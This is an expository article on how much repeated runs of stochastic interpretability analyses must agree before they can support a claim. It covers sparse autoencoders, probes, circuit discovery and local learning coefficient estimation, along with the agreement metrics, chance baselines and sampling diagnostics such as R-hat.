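# How much repeated runs must agree before a stochastic analysis of an AI model can support a claim

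## Analyses that give a different answer each time

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model, whereas ordinary testing examines only the outputs. Researchers study the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers the model computes for each input). A large model has billions of parameters, too many to read one by one, so researchers use analysis tools. Many of these tools involve chance, so their output changes from one run to the next.

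A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many researchers hope that these features are the units the model itself uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations of the same model and changed only the random numbers from which training started. Two such SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only about 30% of their features. Part of the appeal of SAEs had been the prospect of listing every feature in a model and so checking, for example, that it would never lie, but that plan assumes the model has a single list of features.

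The *target model* is the trained model under study, and a *run* is one complete execution of an analysis, from its random start to its output. Computers generate their random choices from a starting number, the *seed*, so the same seed should give the same choices again. In practice, the results can still differ. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a study of interventions on model internals, reports that several detection scores moved by up to 0.21 when the same code was rerun on a different graphics processor, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Even if a seed did fix the output exactly, repeating the run with that seed would not show the other answers that the analysis could have given.

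### Four tools and where chance enters

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Training adjusts both so that the reconstruction is accurate and few entries are active at a time. The result is a dictionary of features, each with a direction in activation space and a strength on any given input. To interpret a feature, the analyst reads the texts on which it is strongest and writes a label, such as "adverbs of frequency". The starting weights and the order of the training data are random. This randomness has lasting effects because SAE training has many local optima that are about equally good, and the starting point helps determine which one a run reaches.

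A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property chosen in advance, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a model's activations. The analyst collects the target model's activations on labelled examples and fits the classifier to them. This gives an accuracy on new examples and, if the probe is linear, a direction in activation space associated with the property. Starting weights usually matter little for a simple linear probe trained to convergence, because the fitting problem has a single minimum. The sample of labelled examples matters more. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend checking probes against both new seeds and new sets of labelled examples.

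Circuit discovery looks for the part of a model that carries out a behaviour. A standard test case uses GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to finish a sentence like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the right answer is Anna. The analyst changes the names to make a corrupted version of the sentence and records the activations it produces. The analyst then copies one of those activations into the model while it processes the original sentence, and measures how far its preference for "Anna" drops. Repeating this for every component or connection gives each one a score, though the analyst can save time by estimating the effects with gradients. The analyst averages the scores over many sentences, and the components or connections that clear a cut-off make up the circuit.

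Measuring one connection's effect on one pair of sentences is deterministic. The randomness comes from which sentences the analyst samples, and sometimes from the corruption, if it consists of random noise. Some newer methods use gradient descent to learn which connections can be removed, and Barez and colleagues point out that this optimisation adds further randomness.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is used to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LLC as a measure of a network's complexity. There are usually many ways to change a trained model's parameters slightly that barely affect its performance, and the LLC describes how fast the room for such changes shrinks as the tolerated loss of performance gets smaller. A low value means there is a lot of room, and hence a simpler model.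 The LLC can't be calculated exactly for a modern network, so SGLD samples parameter settings near the trained ones. It starts at the trained parameters and takes many small steps, each of which combines a push towards lower loss, measured on a small batch of data, with a pull back towards the starting point and random noise. The resulting sequence of parameter settings is called a *chain*. The estimate is the difference between the average loss along the chain and the loss at the start, multiplied by a scaling factor. Every step is random because of both the batch and the noise.

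### What can differ between two runs

Two runs of the same tool can differ in the analysis seed, the data sample, the analytic choices, or the seed used to train the target model. Papers often discuss all four kinds of variation as "robustness", although they have different causes and quite different sizes.

The seed of the analysis is the easiest thing to vary, but many papers still use only one. As a control, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled randomly chosen attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), with the same number per layer as in the circuit under study. For the model Pythia 1B, the control value was 36% with the one seed originally used. Eight further seeds averaged 8%, and 36% was the highest of the nine values. A follow-up search found no mechanism behind the high value. For another model, OLMoE 1B-7B, the original seed had given a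 fairly ordinary value. Extra runs were needed to show that relying on the original seed was badly misleading for Pythia 1B but harmless for OLMoE 1B-7B.

The result of an analysis can vary with the data sampled, just as a poll's percentage can change with a different thousand respondents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat circuit discovery as an estimate from a sample, and found that redrawing the sentences changes which connections are included in the circuit. They distinguish this from sensitivity to method, which more data would not remove.

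Analytic choices are settings, such as the metric, the cut-off or the kind of corruption, that a competent colleague could reasonably have chosen differently. A reader who sees only one analyst's choice is in much the same position as if it had been made at random. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven kinds of setting for GPT-2 small on the "Anna and Tom" type of task, using only options found in published code, and translated each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour sits. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Holding the metric constant reduced the rate of disagreement between statements by about 14 percentage points, while holding the seed constant reduced it by only 0.1 points. A test that changed only the seed would therefore have made the analysis look reliable.

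Mahale cautions that the seed in that comparison selects the sentences, so under the division used here it belongs to the sample of data. Seeds control different things in different papers. In Paulo and Belrose, the seed sets an SAE's starting weights but does not change the data order. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, it changes the split of the prompts, the directions planted in the model and the start of an optimisation, all at once. "Stable across five seeds" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the seed controlled.

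### Retraining the target model

The remaining source of variation is outside the analysis, in the training of the language model itself. A different training seed would have produced a different model. Testing for this requires retraining the model from scratch, which is expensive, so researchers depend on a few public collections of retrained models.

Thousands of papers had studied BERT, a Google language model, through a handful of released copies. In an early study, *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The team worried that researchers were mistaking findings about an *artifact*, one particular trained copy, for findings about the *procedure* that produced it.

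In a case study, Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers on each of the 25 BERT models to decide whom a pronoun refers to. They measured accuracy and gender bias, meaning how closely the classifiers' choices tracked the real share of men and women in each occupation. Accuracy varied little, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. A researcher with one copy of BERT could have reported, in good faith, either almost no bias or a strong one. Because each model's five classifiers had their own seeds, the team could also separate the sources of variation. Some of it came from training the classifiers, but a large part came from BERT.

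They also showed that an analysis can overstate the evidence if it accounts for only one source of variation. Comparing two ways of reducing the bias, they got a p-value of 0.005 (lower means stronger evidence of a difference) when they accounted only for variation between pretraining seeds, and 0.053 when they accounted only for the choice of test examples. Accounting for both gave a p-value of 0.132, so the apparent advantage of one method was no longer convincing.

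The more recent collection, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), adds nine training runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and provides 154 snapshots per run. The seed changes both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Because the software shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, models with different seeds are not trained on exactly the same sequences.

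Whether these models count as stable depends on what one compares. Probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, gave similar results across seeds, and average benchmark accuracy was also consistent. But individual answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Two of the ten largest models were outliers with sudden spikes in their training loss, and a sample of two or three seeds could easily have missed them.

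Llama 3 8B is about twenty times the size of the largest PolyPythia model. Ten 7-billion-parameter models had been trained from different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues noted that they were not public. *Position* (2026) observes that most circuit analysis still concerns a single model, often a single snapshot of it, and it is typically unknown whether the same circuit would exist under another training seed.

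### Three claims from one feature

How many of these sources an analyst has to test depends on what the analyst wants to claim. One of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia 160M had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test of how well it predicts when the feature is active. One-to-one matching with an SAE trained from a different seed paired this feature with one for characters embedded in longer words, which pointed in a nearly unrelated direction.

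One run is enough to establish that "this SAE found a feature for Supreme Court citations", and no later run can make that false. "Pythia 160M has a feature for Supreme Court citations" is a claim about the model, so it shouldn't depend on the analyst's seed, text sample or settings. If the feature appears under some of these choices but not others, a single run no longer supports the claim, though it could still be true because some SAEs may have missed a real feature. Supporting the claim that "models trained like Pythia 160M have a feature for Supreme Court citations" requires SAEs trained on the other nine PolyPythias of that size, because even a hundred more SAEs on the original Pythia would only provide evidence about that one model.

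More variation does not always make a better test, though. If an auditor asks whether one deployed model has a dangerous property, the answer does not depend on whether a retrained version would have it too. Retraining would be needed only to support a claim about other training runs.

### Spread, error and replication

Repeated runs measure *variance*, the spread of the results around their own average. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training recipes, likens this to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In that study, the spread between training seeds was roughly twice the error bar that papers usually quote. Measurements in interpretability can be imprecise too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares four variants of one sparse autoencoder design. On two of the established benchmark scores, differences between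 the variants accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The rest came from the training seed and from when in training the score was taken.

*Bias* is the distance between the average of the runs and the true value, and repeating the analysis does not reveal it. With the SGLD sampler, for example, if the analyst makes the pull towards the starting point too strong, the chain hardly moves, the loss hardly rises, and the estimate comes out too low. This happens in every chain, so the chains agree closely on an estimate that is wrong. Averaging more chains reduces the variance without changing the bias.

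A result can also be repeatable and correctly measured while the claim built on it is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews, with better than trivial accuracy, from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. The model was untrained, but its activations still carried enough information about the words in each review for the probe to work. It would be a mistake to treat that accuracy as evidence that the model understands sentiment, and rerunning the analysis with new seeds would not reveal the mistake.

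For these reasons, it helps to distinguish *repeating* an analysis (same target, data and settings, new seed) from *replicating* it under changed conditions, such as fresh data, other defensible settings or another team. The stability check proposed by Barez and colleagues follows that order. It runs the method with several seeds, separates the findings that persist from those tied to one seed, and then tests whether the key claims also hold under changed settings and reworded inputs. A result that fails repetition is rarely worth trying to replicate, and one that passes has met only the minimum requirement.

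No single standard of agreement suits every analysis, because the kind of agreement needed and the output it should apply to depend on the claim. Two SAEs may reconstruct a model's activations equally well from dictionaries that hardly overlap, which is fine for someone who needs only the reconstruction but not for someone who wants to list the model's features. Mahale is concerned with the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and asks that a second analyst using the same tool on the same system would file something compatible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is strict about tests and error bars but exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses and one odd feature from one SAE can be a good starting point.

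## How agreement is measured, and how much chance alone produces

A run can produce a dictionary of directions, a set of connections, a ranking or a single number, depending on the tool, and each of these needs its own measure of agreement. Most measures have a *chance level*, the score that unrelated outputs would get. Two dictionaries of 16,384 random directions score about 0.16 on one common measure, which has a maximum of 1, and two random circuits of 200 connections score about 0.003 on another. A reader can't tell whether a score of 0.2 is good without knowing the chance level.

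### Comparing two dictionaries

The usual way to compare two SAE features is the cosine of the angle between their directions $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 of one run might correspond to feature 9,031 of another. The analyst therefore has to pair them up before averaging anything.

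The simplest method pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B. For dictionaries of $F$ features, the mean *best-match cosine* is

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\max_{j}\,\cos(a_i,b_j)$$

This takes little compute, but several features in A can end up with the same partner. If one run split a concept into three near-identical features and the other run had only one feature for it, all three would get a high score. Matching from B to A can also give a different result from matching from A to B, so Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, average the two.

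*One-to-one matching* gives every feature in A a different partner in B and chooses the assignment with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds that assignment without trying them all. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, build their proposed standard score on it, the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC):

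$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|\cos(a_i,b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one assignments. With more than two runs, the score is the mean over all pairs of runs. The absolute value treats a direction and its opposite as the same feature. This slightly overstates agreement, because most SAEs allow only non-negative activations, so opposite directions are not interchangeable. Computing time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. For 65,536 features, Song and colleagues needed a few hours per comparison on a multi-core processor.

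The two ways of pairing often agree. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, counted a feature as matched if its partner had a cosine of at least 0.7, and found that both methods matched almost the same set of features. The criterion for a match can matter more. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, also correlates the activations of the best-aligned features, because two features can point in the same direction and still respond to different inputs.

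### Comparing sets, rankings and single numbers

For a set, such as the connections in a circuit, the usual measure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of shared items divided by the number of items in either set:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 200 connections with 100 in common have a Jaccard index of 100/300, or 0.33, although half of each circuit is also in the other. Differences in size also lower the index. A circuit of 10 connections that lies wholly inside one of 10,000 has an index of 0.001 with it. Méloux and colleagues report both the mean and the variance of the index over all pairs of circuits.

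A set leaves out the scores behind it, so a connection just below the cut-off looks the same as one with no effect. *Rank correlation* uses the whole order. If two runs rank the same $n$ components without ties, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of component $i$, Spearman's version is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for unrelated orders. It suits claims about the whole ranking, but it barely changes when components at the top trade places. GPT-2 small has 156 components at the level of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. If two rankings of them differ only in that the first and tenth are swapped, the correlation is still 0.9997. For a claim about which ten components are most important, the Jaccard index of the two top tens is a better measure.

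For a single number, such as an LLC estimate, the *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean:

$$CV=\frac{s}{|\bar{x}|}$$

Méloux and colleagues use the coefficient of variation for circuit error, the share of inputs on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The coefficient makes sense only for quantities with a meaningful zero, and it is unreliable when the mean is near that zero. If circuit error averages 2% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the coefficient is 0.5, which suggests the runs vary a lot. Describing the same runs as 98% agreement with the model gives a coefficient of about 0.01.

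A low coefficient of variation can also come from a tool that returns nearly the same number for every model. The *intraclass correlation* tests for this by measuring several targets repeatedly. The one-way version, as *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* defines it, splits each measurement into an overall mean, an effect of target $i$ and an error in run $j$:

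$$Y_{ij}=\mu+s_i+\epsilon_{ij},\qquad \text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

The coefficient is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between targets. To estimate it from $k$ runs per target, the analyst computes two mean squares. The one between targets estimates $k\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2$, as *Intraclass correlation* explains, and the one within targets estimates $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. This gives

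$$\widehat{\text{ICC}}=\frac{MS_{\text{between}}-MS_{\text{within}}}{MS_{\text{between}}+(k-1)\,MS_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose the true LLCs of ten training snapshots have a standard deviation of 10, and repeated estimates for any one snapshot have a standard deviation of 5. The intraclass correlation is 100/125, or 0.8. If the true values had a standard deviation of only 2, the same tool with the same noise would get 4/29, or 0.14. The score therefore depends on both the tool and the targets, and a score from one set of targets shouldn't be applied to another.

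An ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two runs would be too lenient, because it measures only how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A second run that doubled every estimate would still correlate perfectly with the first. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* uses a two-way intraclass correlation with an extra term for each rater (here, a run), so that a shift in all of one run's estimates can count as disagreement. R-hat, the standard check on sampling chains, also compares variation between chains with variation within them.

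### Where the chance levels come from

The chance level for directions comes from the cosine between a fixed direction and one drawn at random in $d$ dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the fixed direction lies along an axis, the cosine is the random direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the random direction's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d=768$, the width of GPT-2 small, the standard deviation is 0.036. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems, uses the same baseline for its text embeddings.

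A best-match score is the highest of $F$ such cosines, so it is much larger. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between random directions approach a bell curve around 90 degrees as $d$ grows. The probability that one cosine exceeds $t$ is therefore roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, and among $F$ candidates about $Fe^{-dt^2/2}$ will exceed it. The best one lies near the value of $t$ at which this expected number falls to 1:

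$$Fe^{-dt^2/2}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad t\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

With $F=16{,}384$ and $d=768$, this gives 0.16. That is slightly too high because the formula drops a factor from the tail of the bell curve, and a finer approximation gives about 0.14. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a more exact version that came within 0.03% of simulated values for widths from 128 to 1,024. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on a formula can run the matching on two random dictionaries of the same size, as *PhysSAE* does.

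The chance level depends much more on the model's width than on the size of the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 features raises the chance level only from 0.159 to 0.165, but the same formula gives 0.39 for 16,384 features at a width of 128. A mean cosine of 0.4 would therefore be well above chance at the original width but close to chance at a width of 128.

The chance level is different when agreement is measured as the share of features with a cosine above a cut-off, even for the same two dictionaries. Cai and colleagues' results on extreme angles imply that the closest two of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.2. Random features would almost never reach 0.7, so the chance level for the share above 0.7 is practically zero.

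For circuits, the calculation only needs counting. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections on the usual way of dividing it up. If two analysts each drew 200 of them at random, every connection in the first circuit would have a 200/32,491 chance of being in the second, so the circuits would share about 1.2 connections on average. The expected Jaccard index for circuits of $k$ connections out of $E$ is approximately

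$$\frac{k^2/E}{2k-k^2/E}=\frac{k}{2E-k}$$

which is 0.003 for 200 connections. It rises quickly with size, to 0.18 for circuits of 10,000.

### Why beating chance is a weak result

Mahale found a mean Jaccard index of 0.14 between circuits discovered under different settings. This is about 45 times the chance level for circuits of 200 connections, the median size, but Mahale says that beating chance at this scale "is not evidence of much". Two circuits of that size with a Jaccard index of 0.14 would share 49 connections, so about three quarters of each circuit would be absent from the other. The factor of 45 also overstates how far the agreement exceeds chance, because it compares an average over circuits of many sizes with the chance level for one size. More than a quarter of the circuits had 10,000 connections, and larger circuits overlap more by chance.

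Multiples of chance are hard to compare between measures, too. In a small network trained on arithmetic, Liu reports a best-match cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level, which implies a random level of about 0.30. Perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times that, whereas for Mahale's 200-connection circuits it would be more than 300 times chance. A fairer comparison uses the share of the available distance between chance and perfect agreement that the runs have covered:

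$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

On this scale, Liu's dictionaries get 0.61 and Mahale's circuits 0.14, although the circuits had by far the larger multiple.

*Cohen's kappa* applies the same correction to yes-or-no outcomes. Mahale checked whether two circuits gave correct answers on the same examples, and they matched on 60% of them. But two circuits that are each right 72% of the time will also match on about 60% of examples if their errors are independent. Kappa was 0.015, so the raw agreement came almost entirely from the circuits having similar accuracy.

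The random baseline is also easier to beat than it should be, because the directions in real dictionaries aren't spread quite evenly over the whole space. In SAEs trained on the 512-dimensional activations of a small Pythia model, Jedryszek and Crook found that the mean absolute cosine between two features of the same dictionary was 0.043 at one setting, against 0.035 for random directions. Two dictionaries that favour the same part of the space will be more alike than random ones even if they share no features. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore add a stricter control by training SAEs on a model with random weights and measuring how often those features recur.

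Agreement above chance shows that two runs have something in common, which few people would have doubted, since they analysed the same activations with the same method. Failing to beat chance is much more informative. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes briefly trained SAEs whose reconstruction error had apparently settled while the similarity of their decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random level.

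### When a mean and a share disagree

Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs of 1,568 features on images of handwritten digits, three runs per recipe, and computed both the mean best-match cosine and the share of features above 0.7. Two of the recipes used the same penalty on large weights. In the second of them, the decoder also started as a copy of the encoder, and training kept every decoder direction at length 1:

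| Recipe | Mean best-match cosine | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate starting weights, decoder lengths free | 0.51 | 7% |
| Copied starting weights, decoder lengths fixed | 0.39 | 43% |

The first recipe looks more reproducible when judged by mean similarity, but the second has a larger share of features above the cut-off. In the second recipe, the 43% of features above the cut-off contribute at least 0.30 to the mean of 0.39, so the rest can average no more than 0.15, about what random directions would give. Its runs therefore agree well on a large minority of features and hardly at all on the others. In the first recipe, the features below the cut-off average between 0.47 and 0.49, so nearly every feature has a partial match in the other run, more than three times as similar as chance would produce, but few have a close match.

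For someone who wants to reuse individual features, the second recipe is clearly better, so the mean gives the wrong answer here. The share is also flawed, because it depends on the matching rule. For the same runs of the second recipe, the share falls from 43% to 13% under a stricter rule that also requires the encoder directions to match. Leaving out dead features, whose weights have collapsed, then raises it to 23%.

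The same thing can happen with a high average. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for SAEs on Pythia 160M. In the breakdown in their 2025 preprint, 13,640 matched pairs have cosines above 0.58 and 1,320 have cosines below 0.34. A histogram of the matched cosines would show both groups. Paulo and Belrose plotted the distribution and found two peaks. This is a good reason to report the share of pairs above a cut-off, provided the cut-off falls in the gap between the peaks.

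### How much a few runs can show

Comparing every run with every other gives agreement scores that are not independent. Nine SAEs give 36 pairs, and if one SAE trained badly, it lowers the agreement in all eight pairs it belongs to.

A simple case shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a pair's score is a common mean plus an independent deviation for each of its two runs, with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over all pairs of $n$ runs then has variance $4\sigma^2/n$. Treating the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs as independent, each with variance $2\sigma^2$, would instead give $4\sigma^2/(n(n-1))$, which is too small by a factor of $n-1$. With nine runs, the standard error would be too small by a factor of 2.8. This is the worst case, because some disagreement is usually specific to a pair.

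The remedy is to resample whole runs and recompute the average each time. Mahale did this with settings, drawing 10,000 new samples from the 7,561 combinations rather than from the more than 28 million pairs they formed. The method doesn't work well with only a few runs, because many samples contain the same run more than once, and a run agrees perfectly with its own copy. Of the 27 ways to draw three runs from three with replacement, 21 contain a repeat. Mahale ran into this problem with groups of two to five and reported those results without intervals. With so few runs, reporting every pairwise score is more honest.

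Gerasimov and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing one SAE as the reference and asking, for each of its features, how many of $N$ reruns contain a match. Given the reference, the reruns are independent, so the count follows a binomial distribution with an unknown recurrence probability $p$. If a feature recurs in all $N$ reruns, the 95% lower confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% probability:

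$$p^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/N}$$

| Reruns in which the feature recurred | 95% lower bound on recurrence probability |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

Studies commonly use three seeds (*PhysSAE*, Jedryszek and Crook, and Song and colleagues), which allows only two reruns of any given feature. A feature that appears in all three runs could still be absent from most others. Showing that a feature's recurrence probability is at least 0.95 takes 59 reruns without a failure, or 93 with one failure. Gerasimov and colleagues used 95 reruns and count a feature as stable if it recurs in at least 95% of them. A feature that barely meets that threshold, with 91 recurrences, has a lower bound of only about 0.91 on its recurrence probability.

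These bounds hold for a feature chosen before the reruns. If all 16,384 features in a dictionary had a recurrence probability of 0.5, about 2,000 of them would recur in 3 of 3 reruns by luck. An analyst who then picked one of those would need fresh reruns before applying the bound to it. A statement about the whole dictionary, such as the average share of features that recur, is easier to support because it pools thousands of features, although an unusual run can still shift them all together.

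Comparing two methods is a different problem, because the number of runs depends on how large a difference the analyst wants to detect. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, calculated it for two kinds of agent searching a small grid for a ball, one with memory and one without. The setting is reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, so the counts don't carry over to interpretability. Both agents used the same 30 training seeds, which makes the comparison paired. To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes

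$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

seeds, rounded up, where $V$ is the variance of the difference from seed to seed. For success rates this came to 3 seeds for a gap of 20 percentage points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs. The figure of 3 is optimistic, because the formula uses a bell curve and a proper test on three pairs has to clear a much higher bar.

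Those counts imply that the gap varied by about 12 points from seed to seed. Interpretability researchers can use the same formula once someone has measured how much their results vary between seeds. For example, if the difference between two probes' accuracies varied by 3 points from seed to seed, 3 seeds would be enough to detect a 5-point gap.

The study also shows how a yes-or-no verdict loses information. Reveron-Fonseca applied a rule that declares the task "acquired" once success passes a threshold twice in a row. Replaying the saved agents with fresh random choices changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often agents acquired the task would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for the success rate. Three evaluations per agent would cut the 93 to 46 but would barely help with the success rate, because most of its variation came from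 training. A rule that calls a feature "shared" at a cosine of 0.70 and "not shared" at 0.69 loses information in the same way, so a study with few runs does better to report the cosines as well.

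## Agreement between sampling chains and the local learning coefficient

Researchers who estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) usually run several chains and check that they agree. The checks come from Bayesian statistics, where researchers have been refining them since 1992, so they are better developed than the tests of agreement used in work on sparse autoencoders or circuits. They work well for measuring errors that differ between chains, but an LLC estimate also has errors that all the chains share, and these are often much larger.

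### How an estimate is made

The LLC, written $\lambda$, is the exponent in a volume law. If $h$ is the tolerated increase in loss, the volume of nearby parameter settings within that tolerance is proportional to $h^\lambda$ for small $h$, leaving aside a logarithmic factor that appears in some models. To estimate $\lambda$, Lau and colleagues draw parameter settings $w$ with probability proportional to

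$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained setting and $L(w)$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. A larger $n\beta$ makes high-loss settings rarer, and a larger *localisation strength* $\gamma$ keeps the draws closer to $w^*$. Lau and colleagues set $\beta$ to $1/\ln n$, so $n\beta$ is about 1,086 for 10,000 examples.

The SGLD sampler produces the draws one after another:

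$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_{B_t}(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big]+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t$$

The step size is $\epsilon$, $L_{B_t}$ is the loss on a small batch of data, and $\xi_t$ is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. A complete run goes as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the data, the batch size, $\epsilon$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and computes the loss at $w^*$.
2. Each chain starts at $w^*$ and takes a few hundred or a few thousand steps.
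3. The analyst throws away the early steps, the *burn-in*, because they still reflect the starting point.
4. The analyst averages the loss over the remaining $N$ steps. Lau and colleagues save time by reusing the batch losses that the sampler has already computed.
5. Subtracting the starting loss and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the chain's estimate, and the average over chains is the final answer:

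$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}L(w_t)-L(w^*)\right)$$

If $n\beta$ is 1,086, the loss at the trained parameters is 2.00, and the average loss along the chain is 2.05, then the estimated local learning coefficient is $1{,}086 \times (2.05 - 2.00)$, or about 54.

The multiplication by $n\beta$ follows from the volume law. The volume with excess loss close to $h$ is proportional to $h^{\lambda-1}$, the derivative of $h^\lambda$, and the sampler weights it by $e^{-n\beta h}$. The scaled excess loss $x=n\beta h$ therefore has a density proportional to $x^{\lambda-1}e^{-x}$, which is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda$ and variance $\lambda$. A chain around a model with an LLC of 54 should therefore give values of $x$ with a standard deviation of about 7.4. The argument holds only if the volume law is accurate for all the losses the chain visits, so the chain has to stay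 close to the trained model.

### What the cutoffs for R-hat mean

To compute R-hat, the standard check on sampling chains, suppose that $m$ chains each record $N$ values. If $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $S^2$ is the variance of the chain means, then

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}+\frac{S^2}{W}}\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{S^2}{W}}$$

When the chains are long and all sample the same distribution, their means nearly coincide and R-hat is close to 1.

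The *effective sample size* comes from the same two variances. Successive draws in a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them hold less information than 1,000 independent draws. The mean of $k$ independent draws has variance $W/k$. Setting this equal to the observed $S^2$ gives $k=W/S^2$ effective draws per chain, and over all the chains

$$\text{ESS}\approx\frac{mW}{S^2}=\frac{m}{\hat R^2-1}$$

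Software usually estimates the effective sample size from the correlations between successive draws as well, which is more precise with few chains. The formula is still a handy way to translate a cutoff:

| R-hat | Spread of chain means, as a multiple of the spread within chains | Effective draws per chain | Effective draws in four chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.46 | 4.8 | 19 |
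| 1.01 | 0.14 | 50 | 199 |

Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced R-hat in 1992, and for decades most users stopped their chains once it fell below 1.1, or sometimes 1.2. Dootika Vats and Christina Knudson later derived the relation between R-hat and effective sample size, and argued that stopping at 1.1 is much too early. In 2021 Aki Vehtari and colleagues, including Gelman, recommended a cutoff of 1.01 and at least 400 effective draws. They also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so four chains count as eight. With eight chains, Vats and Knudson's formula gives 398 effective draws at an R-hat of 1.01, so the two requirements are about equally strict.

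For the LLC estimate of 54, an R-hat of 1.1 means that single-chain estimates have a standard deviation of about 3.4, so the average of four chains has a standard error of 1.7, or 3%. At an R-hat of 1.01, the standard error is 0.5, or 1%. Either is precise enough for a rough value, but the stricter cutoff matters for small differences. If another snapshot of the model had an estimate of 60, the gap between the two would be 2.5 times its standard error at 1.1 and about 8 times at 1.01.

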